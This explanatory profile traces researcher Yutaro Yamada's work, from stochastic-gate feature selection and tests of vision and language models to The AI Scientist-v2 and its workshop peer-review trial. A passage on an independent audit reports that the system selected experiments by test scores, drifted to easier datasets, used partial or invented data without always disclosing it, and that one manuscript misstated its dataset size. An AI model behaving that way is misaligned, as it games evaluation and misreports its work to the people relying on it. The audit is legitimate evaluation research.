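# Yutaro Yamada: from machine learning research at Yale to The AI Scientist-v2 at Sakana AI

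## Who is Yutaro Yamada, and what was the early research at Yale?

Yutaro Yamada is a machine learning researcher who earned a doctorate in Statistics and Data Science at Yale University and then joined Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo that was founded in 2023 according to its *company info*. Yamada became known in 2025 through The AI Scientist-v2, a system that runs machine learning experiments and drafts papers about them. One of its papers scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. Yamada is listed first among the three equal first authors of the paper describing the system. Yamada's earlier research was more conventional and began with the statistical problem of finding which of many measurements are needed for a prediction.

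### Career record

Yamada described entering the field in *第一回報告書*, the first of a series of reports to the Funai Foundation in Japan. In Yamada's second undergraduate year at Yale, a friend suggested a data science club, and Yamada went on to major in statistics and applied mathematics. After graduating, Yamada stayed at Yale for a year as a researcher, because doctoral programmes look for research results and Yamada had started late. Even so, only Yale made an offer out of nine universities, and it was for a master's degree. Yamada thought it had been a mistake to apply as a theoretical statistician without competition prizes or theory papers at leading venues. The foundation agreed to pay for the master's on condition that Yamada apply again for a doctorate the next year.

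The master's began in autumn 2018. Yamada's personal web page lists the Funai Overseas Scholarship under 2018 and a Masayoshi Son Foundation scholarship under 2019.

Yamada's first industry job came from a first major paper, a preprint on feature selection posted in early autumn 2018. At the end of October, Facebook wrote to ask about it and provisionally offered a research internship, Yamada recounted in *第二回報告書*. The internship ran from July 2019 to January 2020 in Menlo Park, in a team that managed the budget for Facebook's computing infrastructure. In *第四回報告書*, Yamada described researching how to train the company's recommendation models with fewer data samples, then spending several months on engineering to fit the work into a production model. The doctorate therefore started only in January 2020. Two more internships followed, at CyberAgent AI Lab in Tokyo (June to July 2021) and at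 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle (June 2023 to January 2024).

Yamada must have finished the doctorate and joined Sakana AI between May 2024 and spring 2025. In May 2024, Yamada's page still described a Ph.D. student. The speaker's biography for Yamada's talk on *The AI Scientist-v2* at a workshop in spring 2025 refers to the doctorate in the past tense, credits the Masason Fellowship with supporting it, and lists Yamada as a research scientist at Sakana AI. Neither page gives a dissertation title, an adviser or a starting date at the company.

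More than one researcher appears to have published under the name Yutaro Yamada. The bibliography site CSAuthors has a single entry, *Yutaro Yamada*, with at least 25 papers from 2015 to 2025. Alongside the Yale work, it includes papers on surgical robots, on estimating water intake from the sound of swallowing, and on evolutionary algorithms. None of these is on Yamada's own page or resembles anything there. But that page is incomplete. It also lacks a 2018 preprint on defending image classifiers against attack, which fits the Yale work well, so a paper's absence from the page is only a reason to doubt that this Yamada wrote it.

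### Training, language models and peer review

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with examples that have known answers. The network makes a prediction for each example, and a loss function combines the errors into a single number, the loss. Calculus then gives the gradient, which shows how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. This method depends on small changes in a weight producing small changes in the loss. Much of Yamada's first major paper is about a case where that condition doesn't hold.

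A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It can produce an answer, an essay or a computer program by predicting one piece after another.

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences such as ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. For the main programme, several reviewers score each paper, the authors reply, and a more senior reviewer recommends a decision. Most submissions are rejected. The same conferences host workshops, which are small, separately organised meetings on a single topic. Workshops take short papers and early results, and they usually accept a much larger share of submissions, so a workshop acceptance is weaker evidence of quality. Yamada's feature selection paper was accepted through the main review at ICML, whereas The AI Scientist-v2 was tested through workshop review.

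### Stochastic gates

Feature selection means choosing the few input variables that a model needs for its predictions. Yamada, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2020) proposed a way for a neural network to do this while it learns, in *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates*. Yamada and Ofir Lindenbaum declared equal contributions and shared first authorship. Their co-authors were Sahand Negahban and Yuval Kluger, who was the corresponding author. The work was a collaboration between statistics and biomedicine. The affiliations include Yale's statistics and pathology departments, and the National Institutes of Health provided several of the grants.

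Biomedical applications explain the interest in the problem. One breast cancer dataset in the paper has 24,368 genes and 1,980 patients. With so many more genes than patients, a flexible model can find coincidental patterns and then fail on new patients. A model that needs only a handful of genes is less likely to do this. It also makes testing cheaper and lets a biologist check whether those genes make sense.

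Gradient descent cannot work with the obvious penalty, a count of the variables the model uses, because the slope of that count is zero almost everywhere. If the model multiplies a gene's measurement by a weight of 0.30, changing the weight to 0.29 leaves the number of genes in use the same. The count falls by one only when the weight reaches exactly zero. The gradient therefore gives no information about which genes to drop. Trying every subset is also infeasible, since 500 variables have 2⁵⁰⁰ subsets, which is more than 10¹⁵⁰.

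Statisticians usually avoid this problem with the Lasso, a method from 1996 that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute sizes instead of their number. It works well for linear models, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. But it shrinks the weights it keeps, and it misses variables that matter only in combination. Putting the same penalty on the input weights of a neural network doesn't help much, because gradient descent leaves many weights small but not zero, and someone has to pick a cut-off afterwards.

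*Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018), the long preprint version of the paper, starts instead from a random version of the problem. Each variable is kept with some probability, and training adjusts these probabilities. The expected number of kept variables is the sum of the probabilities, so it changes smoothly as they do. The preprint proves that the ideal answer is still to always keep the relevant variables and never keep the rest, under two assumptions: each relevant variable adds some information about the target beyond all the others, and the remaining variables add nothing once the relevant ones are known.

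That handles the penalty but not the prediction loss. Computing the exact gradient of the loss requires averaging over every possible pattern of coin flips. An estimate from a few flips is so noisy that even its sign can be wrong, and gradient descent would then push a probability in the wrong direction.

The stochastic gate solves this by replacing the coin with a random, trainable switch that can also take values between 0 and 1. The network multiplies each input variable by its own gate:

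z = max(0, min(1, μ + ε))

Here μ is a number learned during training, and ε is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, drawn again at every step. The max and min clip their sum to between 0 and 1. Because the noise is added to μ, a small change in μ changes z by the same amount whenever z is strictly between those limits. Gradient descent can therefore adjust μ like any other weight.

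A gate is open when z is above 0, which happens when ε is greater than −μ. The probability of that is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Adding up these probabilities over all the variables gives the expected number of open gates, and training minimises

average prediction loss + λ · Σ Φ(μ/σ)

where λ sets the price of an open gate.

The paper uses σ = 0.5 and starts every gate at μ = 0.5. Since μ/σ is then 1 and Φ(1) is about 0.84, each gate starts with an 84% chance of being open, and a network with 500 inputs starts with about 421 open gates on average. If a variable doesn't help prediction, the loss doesn't consistently push its μ up, while the penalty pushes it down at every step. Once μ falls to −0.5, μ/σ is −1 and the gate has only a 16% chance of being open. If a variable is useful, closing its gate makes the predictions worse,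 which pushes μ back up. After training, the method removes the noise and sets each gate to μ, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, so it drops variables with μ at or below zero.

σ is set to 0.5 because that value makes the slope of the penalty steepest when μ is 0.5, as it is at the start of training. Useless variables therefore start with the strongest possible push towards removal.

The noise also allows a variable to return after it has been dropped. Without noise, a variable that drops to zero early in training has a gradient of zero from then on and can never return. With noise, a closed gate occasionally opens again, and the variable can be retested. In one run plotted in the paper, a relevant variable came back this way after about 4,000 passes through the data.

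The type of noise also matters. In 2017, Louizos, Welling and Kingma had designed a similar gate, the Hard-Concrete, with logistic noise, which produces extreme values more often than Gaussian noise does. They wanted to make networks smaller, so it hardly mattered which weights were removed. In feature selection the choice is central, because a biologist would have little use for a method that picked different genes every time. Yamada and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten 3s from 8s using about six pixels, and repeated this from 20 random starting points. The two kinds of gate were about equally accurate, at 92.4% for the Gaussian gates and 91.7% for the Hard-Concrete. But the Hard-Concrete picked noticeably different pixels from run to run, and the variance in how many it picked was 3.8, against 1 for the Gaussian version.

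### How well the gates worked

The first tests used artificial data, where the right answer is known. In one test, 5 of 500 variables determined the class of each example and the other 495 were noise. There were only 450 training examples. Over 20 repetitions, the gates beat all competing methods at separating the 5 from the 495. Methods based on decision trees ranked the relevant variables about as highly, but were worse at setting the cutoff between relevant and irrelevant variables.

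A second test used the exclusive-or function, in which the answer is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Linear methods cannot detect this pattern, because neither input helps predict the answer without the other. Only the tree methods and both kinds of gates consistently ranked the two relevant inputs highest.

Correlated variables are a harder case and closer to real biology, where the activity levels of genes tend to rise and fall together. The test data had 5 informative variables, 15 random mixtures of them and 480 columns of noise, with 1% of the labels flipped. Accuracy peaked when the gates kept 5 variables, and the method selected 5 over a wide range of λ. The Lasso and random forests (a tree method) did not indicate the true number as clearly.

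On nine real datasets of text, sound, images and cells, with between 617 and 47,236 variables, the gates did better than the linear methods. Tree methods were slightly ahead in places, though they need retraining for each new set of variables. For the cell data, the task was to tell two types of T-cell apart from the activity of their genes. The network trained on a tenth of about 20,700 cells, and 20 to 30 genes were enough. (The paper is inconsistent about how many genes it started from: 17,126 in one place and 11,382 in another.)

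The most striking results come from breast cancer data, where the aim was to predict which patients would survive longer. The researchers assembled 221 variables: 16 genes from an established clinical test, 5 clinical facts such as age at diagnosis, and 200 other genes picked at random as distractions. They added gates to DeepSurv, an earlier neural network for survival prediction that Kluger had co-written. They scored the predictions with the concordance index, which measures how well the predicted order of survival times matches the real one, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect.

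| Method | Concordance index (standard deviation over 5 splits) | Variables used |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSurv with stochastic gates | 0.633 (0.005) | 2 |
| Random survival forest | 0.626 (0.006) | 221 |
| DeepSurv with Hard-Concrete gates | 0.615 (0.007) | 14 on average |
| DeepSurv | 0.612 (0.009) | 221 |
| Linear survival model with Lasso | 0.580 (0.003) | 44 |

The method's lead over the random survival forest is about as large as the variation between splits, so it is weak evidence of better performance. The main achievement is matching the forest with 2 variables instead of 221. But the method also discarded at least 19 of the 21 variables that had been included because they were expected to matter. That is fine for someone designing the shortest adequate test, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted a list of all the genes involved in the disease.

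This is partly a limit of the problem itself. If two genes carry the same information, no method can determine from the predictions alone which one to keep, as Yamada and colleagues acknowledged. The gates also have limits. The user has to tune λ, and the best value differs between datasets. When the signal is weak, training until every gate has settled can overfit the rest of the network, so the researchers recommended stopping early and applying a cut-off such as 0.5. This brings back a little of the arbitrary thresholding they had criticised in earlier methods. They also ran the comparisons of their own method, although they tuned the competing methods with the same software.

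The theory also has a gap, because the proof about coins concerns the ideal solution and does not guarantee that gradient descent will find it. Yamada returned to this problem with Soham Jana, Henry Li and Lindenbaum in a paper on when gates recover the correct variables in linear models, published in *Signal Processing* in 2023. For neural networks, the evidence for the gates in the 2020 paper is experimental. The team also released the method as a free software library, *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates (STG)*, for the programming languages Python and R.

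### Adversarial training and the turn to vision

An earlier interest in adversarial training shaped the rest of Yamada's doctorate. Yamada had written a paper on the subject with Negahban and Uri Shaham, a co-author of DeepSurv. It came out as a preprint in 2015 and in the journal *Neurocomputing* in 2018. Deliberate changes to an image, often too small for a person to see, can make a neural network misclassify it. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by training the network on such altered images. The paper treats this as robust optimisation, in which the network minimises its loss on the worst input close to each training example.

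After the months at Facebook, Yamada decided to work on machine vision in earnest. In *第五回報告書*, Yamada suspected that a model with a proper grasp of three-dimensional shape, like that of human vision, would be less vulnerable both to such attacks and to superficial changes in the pixels. Changing subject was easy in Yale's statistics department because the university paid doctoral students directly rather than from an adviser's grant. By mid-2021, in *第七回報告書*, Yamada was describing two schools of thought in the field, one that expected big data and big models to solve everything eventually and one that wanted neural network research to help explain the brain. Yamada leaned towards the second but had noticed that reviewers from the first could be hard on such papers, and was aiming for the middle ground in published work.

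## What did Yamada find when testing vision and language models?

From 2021, Yamada's papers mostly tested what trained models could and couldn't do. Yamada's results in this section date from before 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

Yamada first tested his suspicion that vision models would be harder to fool if they had a grasp of three-dimensional shape. The 2021 workshop paper *Exploiting 3D Shape Bias towards Robust Vision* introduced Geon3D, a set of images of simple shapes. Networks that learned to reconstruct 3D objects from pictures before adversarial training resisted attacks better than networks given adversarial training alone. But in the later journal paper *Three-Dimensional Reconstruction Pre-Training as a Prior to Improve Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Yamada, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that this pre-training had no benefit for shapes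 on a plain black background, and some benefit for textured backgrounds and more realistic objects. They trained each network only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Yamada was also first author of *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, written with Mayu Otani of the Japanese company CyberAgent. Engineers often take a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and retrain it for another task. Yamada and Otani (2022) tested whether resistance to blur, noise and bad weather survives this retraining, and found that it does only in part. When fully retrained to find objects in a scene, an ordinary Swin Transformer (a newer type of network) lost less accuracy on damaged images than older networks specially trained to resist such damage. On a small image classification task, the special training gave no advantage.

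Yamada was fourth of five authors on *Evaluating GPT-4 and ChatGPT on Japanese Medical Licensing Examinations* (Kasai, Kasai and colleagues, 2023), an early test of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. GPT-4 passed all six exams from 2018 to 2023, but scored well below the students' majority answers. In 2022, it got 228 of 297 points on the general section, where the pass mark was 214 and the majority answers would have earned 287. The older ChatGPT model sometimes chose options that the exam prohibits, such as helping a dying patient end his life, which is illegal in Japan.

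### Finding the way from a written description

Psychologists had found that people can learn a hidden layout just from seeing a sequence of items drawn from it. *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (Yamada, Bao et al., 2023) tested whether language models, which have never moved through physical space, could do something similar. Yamada and Yihan Bao shared first authorship, and their co-authors were Andrew Lampinen, Jungo Kasai and Ilker Yildirim. The paper appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024.

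Each question describes a walk. The walker moves one step at a time and finds an object at each new place. The last step leads back to a place the walker has already visited, and the model has to name the object there. In one of the simplest questions, the walker goes round the four corners of a square, starting at the bottom left. With that corner as (0, 0), the walk looks like this:

| Move | Position | Object |
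|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | box turtle |
| Right | (1, 0) | table lamp |
| Up | (1, 1) | American black bear |
| Left | (0, 1) | hand plane |
| Down | (0, 0) | ? |

The last position is the same as the first, so the answer is the box turtle. The model has to work out that the move left cancels the move right and the move down cancels the move up, because the question doesn't mention coordinates or say that the walker has returned. The researchers chose the objects at random, so knowing which things usually go together doesn't help.

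The main test used eight steps and four layouts: a 3 by 3 square grid, a ring of 12 points, a triangular grid and a honeycomb of hexagons. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT at the time) and several versions of Meta's Llama 2, including one specialised for code. The models were told to answer without explanation, so they couldn't write out the positions as in the table above, which makes the test considerably harder.

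For comparison, the researchers recruited 23 people online and kept the 180 answers from the 18 who passed a set of easy check questions.

| Layout | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 90% | 69% |
| Ring | 78% | 22% |
| Triangular grid | 58% | 20% |
| Hexagonal grid | 41% | 5% |

A random guess among the eight objects would be right 12.5% of the time. GPT-4 scored far above that on the square grid, a little above it on the ring and triangles, and below it on the hexagons. GPT-3.5 scored below chance on all four. The largest Llama model and the code model showed the same pattern as GPT-4 but with lower accuracy, and the two smallest Llama models got almost nothing right.

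The researchers suggested that square grids were easier because GPT-4's training text contained so many of them, in the form of tables, city streets and programming exercises about mazes. Turning the square grid by 45 degrees barely lowered GPT-4's score, which was still 66%. People also did worst on triangular and hexagonal grids, which are unfamiliar and awkward to describe.

A statistical analysis of 6,100 GPT-4 answers separated the effect of the layout from that of the walk's length. Each extra step cut the odds of a correct answer by about 29%. Using a hexagonal grid instead of a square one, with the same number of steps, cut the odds by about 90%. The number of connections in the grid made no clear difference.

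Yamada and Bao's team also tested the models on family trees of objects, asking questions such as which object is another's cousin. GPT-4 did worse on these than on square grids but better than on rings. GPT-3.5 and the Llama models did better on trees than on squares, so GPT-4's skill with square grids was unusual among the models of 2023.

That skill was narrow. In another test, the walk covered every point of a rectangle, and GPT-4 had to give the rectangle's height and width. It was right 61% of the time for 3 by 4 rectangles, but only 10% of the time for 2 by 6 rectangles, which have the same area, and almost never for 2 by 12 rectangles.

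### Did GPT-4 have a map?

When GPT-4 was wrong, it nearly always named an object from somewhere else in the layout, so the researchers could measure how far that object was from the correct one. If the model had something like a map, its wrong answers should be closer to the correct location than random guesses would be.

On the square grid, GPT-4 was more likely than a random guesser to name an object one step from the correct one. But a model that mixed up nearby words in the description of a walk would make many of the same mistakes, because objects mentioned one after the other are also neighbours on the grid. GPT-4 did tend to name objects mentioned right next to the correct one.

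Better evidence comes from questions that listed the whole map first, row by row, and then described a walk across it. In a 3 by 3 grid, the object directly below another comes three names later in the list, and the object two rows down comes six names later. GPT-4's errors spiked at distances of three and six, which means it was confusing objects in the same column. If it had treated the map as one list of nine names, its errors should have become steadily rarer with distance along the list. The spikes are hard to explain unless GPT-4 was using the two-dimensional layout in some way.

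This falls well short of proving that GPT-4 had an internal map. Yamada and colleagues looked only at the answers, not what happened inside the network. A model that kept three separate lists, one for each row, and miscounted a single move down would also end up in the right column of the wrong row. The near misses occurred only on square grids. On triangular grids, the wrong answers were no closer to the right place than random guesses, and on hexagonal grids, GPT-4 often named the first object of the walk.

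*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a model that really understands a space should do equally well with any equivalent description of it. GPT-4 didn't meet this standard. It scored 57% when the map was described row by row, 50% when the objects were listed in random order with their coordinates, and 44% when the description snaked back and forth through the grid. Adding coordinates to the snaking description raised its score to 53%. This suggests that GPT-4 was partly looking up labelled positions and had more trouble when it had to work them out from the moves.

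Newer models are much better at this kind of problem. In *Grid Spatial Understanding*, Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026) tested models on walks described with coordinates, some of which used "left" and "right" relative to the way the walker was facing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got every navigation question right, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 71% when following such directions in two dimensions. Sidhu and Hockenmaier accepted that Gemini has spatial understanding of this sort, although it still made mistakes on questions that combined navigation with recognising block structures. But they also trained a model with fewer than a billion weights to give such directions with 95% accuracy, so a high score can come from practice on one kind of problem.

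Low scores are just as hard to interpret. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave written descriptions of household scenes to thirteen models, most of them small or not the latest. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 89% on simple facts about objects but only about 23% on questions about directions and changes of viewpoint. In a pilot study, people given only the same text got none of the viewpoint questions right, which Pan and colleagues blamed on the difficulty of holding a whole scene in memory from text alone. People do have a sense of space, so failing a test like this doesn't show that a model has none.

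### Why a model called a lemon purple

Yamada had already found a similar problem in vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Many could recognise the things in a picture without keeping track of which property belonged to which thing. Yamada, Yingtian Tang and colleagues (2022) called this concept association bias in *When are Lemons Purple?*. Yamada and Tang were equal first authors, and the paper appeared at the language research conference EMNLP in 2023.

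They mainly tested CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021. CLIP turns an image into one list of numbers and a sentence into another, and scores how well the two match. Its training raised the scores of images paired with their own captions and lowered the scores of mismatched pairs, a method called contrastive training. Because CLIP can't write an answer, the researchers tested it on a lemon by putting five colours in turn into a sentence about the lemon's colour and taking the version that best matched the image.

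CLIP chose the right colour 93% of the time when the picture showed a single fruit or vegetable. The researchers then made 494 images with two different ones side by side. When asked the colour of one, CLIP was right only 1% of the time, and 93% of the time it chose the colour of the other. For example, when a lemon and an aubergine appeared together, it called the lemon purple and the aubergine yellow.

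Random guessing among five colours would be right 20% of the time, so CLIP was clearly not just failing to detect the lemon. Yamada and colleagues proposed that it treats a picture and a sentence as two unordered bags of concepts and looks for the best overall match. The word "lemon" already covers both the lemon and its yellow colour, because the two go together so often. "Purple" is strongly associated with aubergines, so "purple lemon" also covers the aubergine and therefore matches more of the picture than "yellow lemon" does.

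If this is right, the bias should disappear when the colours are unnatural, because the word "lemon" doesn't account for the red of a red lemon. The researchers tested this with pictures made by an image generator. CLIP chose the colour of the object it was asked about 44% of the time and the other object's colour 52% of the time, which is close to chance. The result supports the explanation, but CLIP still couldn't tell which of the two visible colours belonged to the lemon.

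To compare models, the researchers defined a score:

bias = (share choosing the other object's colour − share choosing the right colour + 1) / 2

The score is 0 for a model that is always right, 0.5 for one that picks the two colours equally often, and 1 for one that always swaps them. The table includes BLIP, which has three parts with different training goals, and OFA, which learned only by generating its output piece by piece, as language models do.

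| Model | Right colour | Other object's colour | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1% | 93% | 0.96 |
| BLIP, contrastive part | 9% | 88% | 0.90 |
| BLIP, image-text matching part | 12% | 84% | 0.86 |
| BLIP, caption-writing part | 44% | 47% | 0.52 |
| OFA | 86% | 8% | 0.11 |

The pattern suggests that contrastive training is the main cause. It isn't conclusive, because OFA differs from CLIP in design as well as training. The comparison within BLIP is a fairer test, and it supports the same explanation.

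The researchers tried to reduce the bias by adding a layer to CLIP that processes the image and text together, and training it to answer questions about pictures. The bias score fell to 0.37, but accuracy on the unnaturally coloured pictures also fell, from 44% to 22%, and the model usually named a colour that wasn't in the picture. It had apparently learned what colour lemons usually are instead of how to identify a lemon's colour from the picture.

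### L3GO, an agent that builds objects in parts

Image generators had a related problem with unusual objects. In early 2024, DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, couldn't draw a chair with five legs, even after five attempts with human feedback. In *L3GO*, Yamada, Chandu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to do the planning instead. Yamada wrote the paper with Yejin Choi and other researchers from the Allen Institute for AI, and with Yildirim at Yale.

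L3GO is an agent, meaning a language model that takes actions and receives the results. It uses GPT-4 to build objects in the 3D modelling program Blender, one part at a time:

1. GPT-4 names a part and gives its size, starting with a central one such as the seat of a chair. A second prompt to GPT-4 checks the name and rejects vague ones. "Leg" has to become "front right leg", for example.
2. GPT-4 decides where the part should attach, then writes a short program to calculate its position. It does this three times and takes a majority vote on the coordinates.
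3. GPT-4 chooses one of five basic shapes, such as a cube or a cylinder, and Blender adds it to the object.
4. The software checks whether the new part floats free of the rest or lies entirely inside another part. If so, GPT-4 has to place it again.
5. GPT-4 looks at the list of parts and decides whether the object is finished.

GPT-4 gets only text feedback during this process, with no images of the object. At the end, an image generator turns the plain grey model into a more realistic picture.

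The first evaluation used 13 ordinary kinds of object, such as cars and lamps, with ten attempts at each. People correctly identified 58% of L3GO's objects, compared with 45% when GPT-4 wrote all the code in one go and about 40% for ReAct and Reflexion, two general-purpose agent methods that the researchers had adapted to Blender. They identified 89% of the models made by human designers. Yamada and colleagues pointed out that L3GO did much worse on ordinary objects than existing image generators, which could nearly always draw them.

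L3GO's advantage was in following unusual instructions. The researchers wrote 50 prompts, such as a mug with two handles, and asked people which of two systems' results fitted the description better. People preferred L3GO to DALL-E 3 and two other leading generators. They still preferred it to the two 2D generators when the researchers told those to produce plain grey objects, so picture style doesn't explain the result. But the set of prompts was small, and the team designed it around the weakness that L3GO was meant to fix.

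The researchers also tested the system with parts removed, this time using a vision-language model as the judge. The full system scored 60%. It scored 52% without the check for loose or buried parts and 59% without the programs for calculating positions. The choice of language model mattered more. Replacing GPT-4 with Mixtral, an open model, in the simpler ReAct agent cut the score from 42% to 14%.

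L3GO broadly resembles The AI Scientist-v2 in that both use a language model to write code, run it and repair failures. This doesn't show that one grew out of the other, since L3GO's approach came from earlier agents. Their tasks also differ greatly. L3GO builds one object in a single sequence, while The AI Scientist-v2 branches into many experiments, and software can detect a floating chair leg far more easily than a bad experiment.

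## What did Yamada build in The AI Scientist-v2, and what did its test show?

Yamada wrote the program that The AI Scientist-v2 uses to choose and run its experiments. Yamada, Robert Tjarko Lange and Cong Lu were joint first authors of the April 2025 paper describing the system (Yamada, Lange et al., 2025). According to the paper's contribution statement, Yamada co-led the project and coded "the core tree-search and template-free version". Yamada also ran paper-generation experiments, helped choose which AI-written papers to submit, checked their code and wrote detailed analyses of them.

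According to the statement, Lange, Cong Lu and Chris Lu started the project. All three had written the 2024 paper on the first version of The AI Scientist, but Yamada was not an author of that paper. Lange built core parts of the component that checks figures and adapted the system to the workshop. Cong Lu worked on how the system generates ideas and writes papers. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia and David Ha of Sakana AI supervised.

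*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), published in *Nature* in March 2026, covers both versions of the system and describes Yamada's coding role in almost the same words. Its four shared first authors are listed alphabetically by first name (Chris Lu, Cong Lu, Robert Lange and Yutaro Yamada), so Yamada's place at the end of the four does not reflect the size of his contribution.

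### What the first version lacked

The first version of The AI Scientist required a person to write code for a working experiment, called a template, for each new topic. The system then proposed changes to that code and tried them out. Each change built on the last, and Yamada and colleagues found that this often led to short-sighted experiments.

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tried that version on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. Writing the template took them 15 hours, but each manuscript cost only about $6. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven finished manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment was supposed to compare four settings but used the same setting throughout. The system also rated all twelve ideas as novel, although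 several were established techniques.

Beel and colleagues used a single dataset and a single template, so these rates are rough even for the first version. They don't apply to The AI Scientist-v2, because Yamada's search replaced the part of the system that ran the experiments.

### How the search works

The AI Scientist-v2 begins with a broad topic. A language model proposes research ideas, each with a hypothesis and a list of experiments, and searches a database of scientific papers to check whether someone has already done the work. The system then takes an idea through four stages:

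| Stage | Work | When it ends | Maximum nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary investigation | Write a simple version of the experiment | A basic prototype runs | 21 |
| 2. Tuning | Adjust settings such as the size of each training step | Training settles down and the code runs on at least two datasets | 12 |
| 3. Research agenda | Run the main experiments | The computing budget runs out | 12 |
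| 4. Ablation | Remove or change parts of the method to see which ones matter | The computing budget runs out | 12 |

If the main experiments finish much faster than expected, the system suggests making them more complex.

Each stage has its own agentic tree search. A node in the tree is one experiment, with its code, results, figures and status, and it goes through the following cycle:

1. A language model writes a plan and the Python code to carry it out.
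2. The computer runs the code. If it crashes, the system saves the error message and marks the node as buggy.
3. If the code runs, another script plots the results.
4. A vision-language model inspects the plots. If it finds a problem, such as a missing legend or a misleading graph, the system marks the node as buggy too. Otherwise the node counts as non-buggy.

The system then picks several nodes to extend at the same time. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy node and prompts the language model to fix it using the saved error message. Otherwise, it picks the most promising non-buggy node and prompts the model to improve it. Each attempt becomes a new node that branches off from the old one, so a bad change affects only its own branch, and the search can go back to an earlier experiment.

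At the end of a stage, a language model picks the best node as the starting point for the next stage. The system also repeats the chosen experiment with different random seeds so that the paper can report an average and a spread.

Yamada and colleagues took the basic approach from AIDE, an earlier program for machine learning engineering. AIDE gives each node a numerical score, such as accuracy on held-out data, and its search follows the best scores. A research project rarely has one number to maximise, so in The AI Scientist-v2 a language model compares the nodes by their performance, how training went and the quality of the plots.

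For the 2025 paper, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code, and OpenAI's GPT-4o gave feedback on results and figures. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 revised the manuscripts. Each experiment could run for up to an hour, and each paper could take up to 15 hours. The four stages allow 57 nodes, which could take 57 hours if run one at a time. To finish within 15 hours, the search must run experiments in parallel, and many of them must be short.

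Lu and colleagues illustrated one real run, on the problem of shortcuts. For example, if most of the 3s in a set of training images are red, a network may learn to recognise the colour red instead of the shape of a 3. The system proposed slowing down learning in the weights that pick up such easy clues. It first built a set of handwritten digits with biased colours and wrote an initial version of the method. It then tuned how strongly to suppress the easy clues. Other nodes fixed a crash, rebalanced the mix of colours and digits, and added photographs of celebrities and birds. The ablations varied details such as the length of the warm-up period and the strength of the penalty.

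### Can a language model pick the best experiment?

The search depends on the language model choosing good nodes, and an independent test found a serious problem with how it chooses them. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested The AI Scientist-v2 and another system on an invented puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes. Because Anthropic had retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they replaced it with OpenAI's o3-mini.

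Machine learning researchers normally split their data into three parts. They train on one, use a second (the validation data) to choose between methods, and keep the third (the test data) for a final check. Choosing a method by its test score makes the score misleadingly high, because some methods do well on the test data by luck.

Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst, and reversed the order of their test scores while leaving the training and validation results unchanged. Both systems then favoured candidates with high test scores, even when their other results were poor. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same candidate.

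Luo and colleagues also asked The AI Scientist-v2 to choose from 20 datasets in five levels of difficulty. It chose the easiest level 18% of the time without further information, and 47% of the time when it could see the best previous score on each dataset. In other tests, it sometimes used only part of the data it had received, or made up new data, and did not always disclose this in its paper. However, they found no sign that it trained on test data or deliberately reported only the most flattering measures.

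### The workshop test

The team tested the system at the ICBINB workshop, part of the 2025 ICLR conference. The workshop is for research on the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that didn't work. Its organisers and the ICLR leadership agreed to the experiment, and the University of British Columbia gave ethics approval.

Ashwinee Panda, a University of Maryland researcher who was organising another ICLR workshop, said that Sakana AI had asked to run the experiment there and that the organisers had refused, according to *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025). Panda also criticised submitting AI-generated papers without giving organisers the right to refuse, but that criticism doesn't apply to the ICBINB test, where the organisers had a choice.

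People made several decisions along the way:

- They gave the system the workshop's theme, and it generated about 20 ideas. They then changed the prompt to favour practical subjects such as agriculture and public health, and got about 20 more.
- They picked three of these roughly 40 ideas.
- They had the system carry out each idea several times, and picked the best manuscript for each.

The team did not edit the text, code or figures of the chosen papers, but they did help with the data for one of them, on detecting crop pests. The system had trouble getting real-world datasets from the internet, so the team downloaded the images by hand and kept only a tenth of them. The finished manuscript still gave the full number of images, 25,126.

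Yamada and colleagues gave conflicting accounts of what the reviewers knew. They wrote in one passage that reviewers knew in advance that some papers might be AI-generated and could decline to review them, and in another that reviewers learned of the experiment only afterwards. The I Can't Believe It's Not Better workshop's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) support the first account, since they informed reviewers that 3 of the 43 submissions were AI-generated and gave them until 11 February to opt out. Reviewers didn't know which three, but the warning could have made them more suspicious or more curious.

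The team published these scores, out of 10:

| Subject of the paper | Scores in the published reviews | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 6, 7, 6 | Above the acceptance threshold |
| Label noise and calibration | 3, 3 | Rejected |
| Pest detection | 3, 7, 4 | Rejected |

The successful paper's average of 6.33 put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. But the scores were noisy. One reviewer gave the pest paper a 7, as high as any score for the successful paper, while another gave it a clear rejection. And one of the successful paper's 6s came from a reviewer whose confidence rating meant they had quite likely misunderstood central parts of it.

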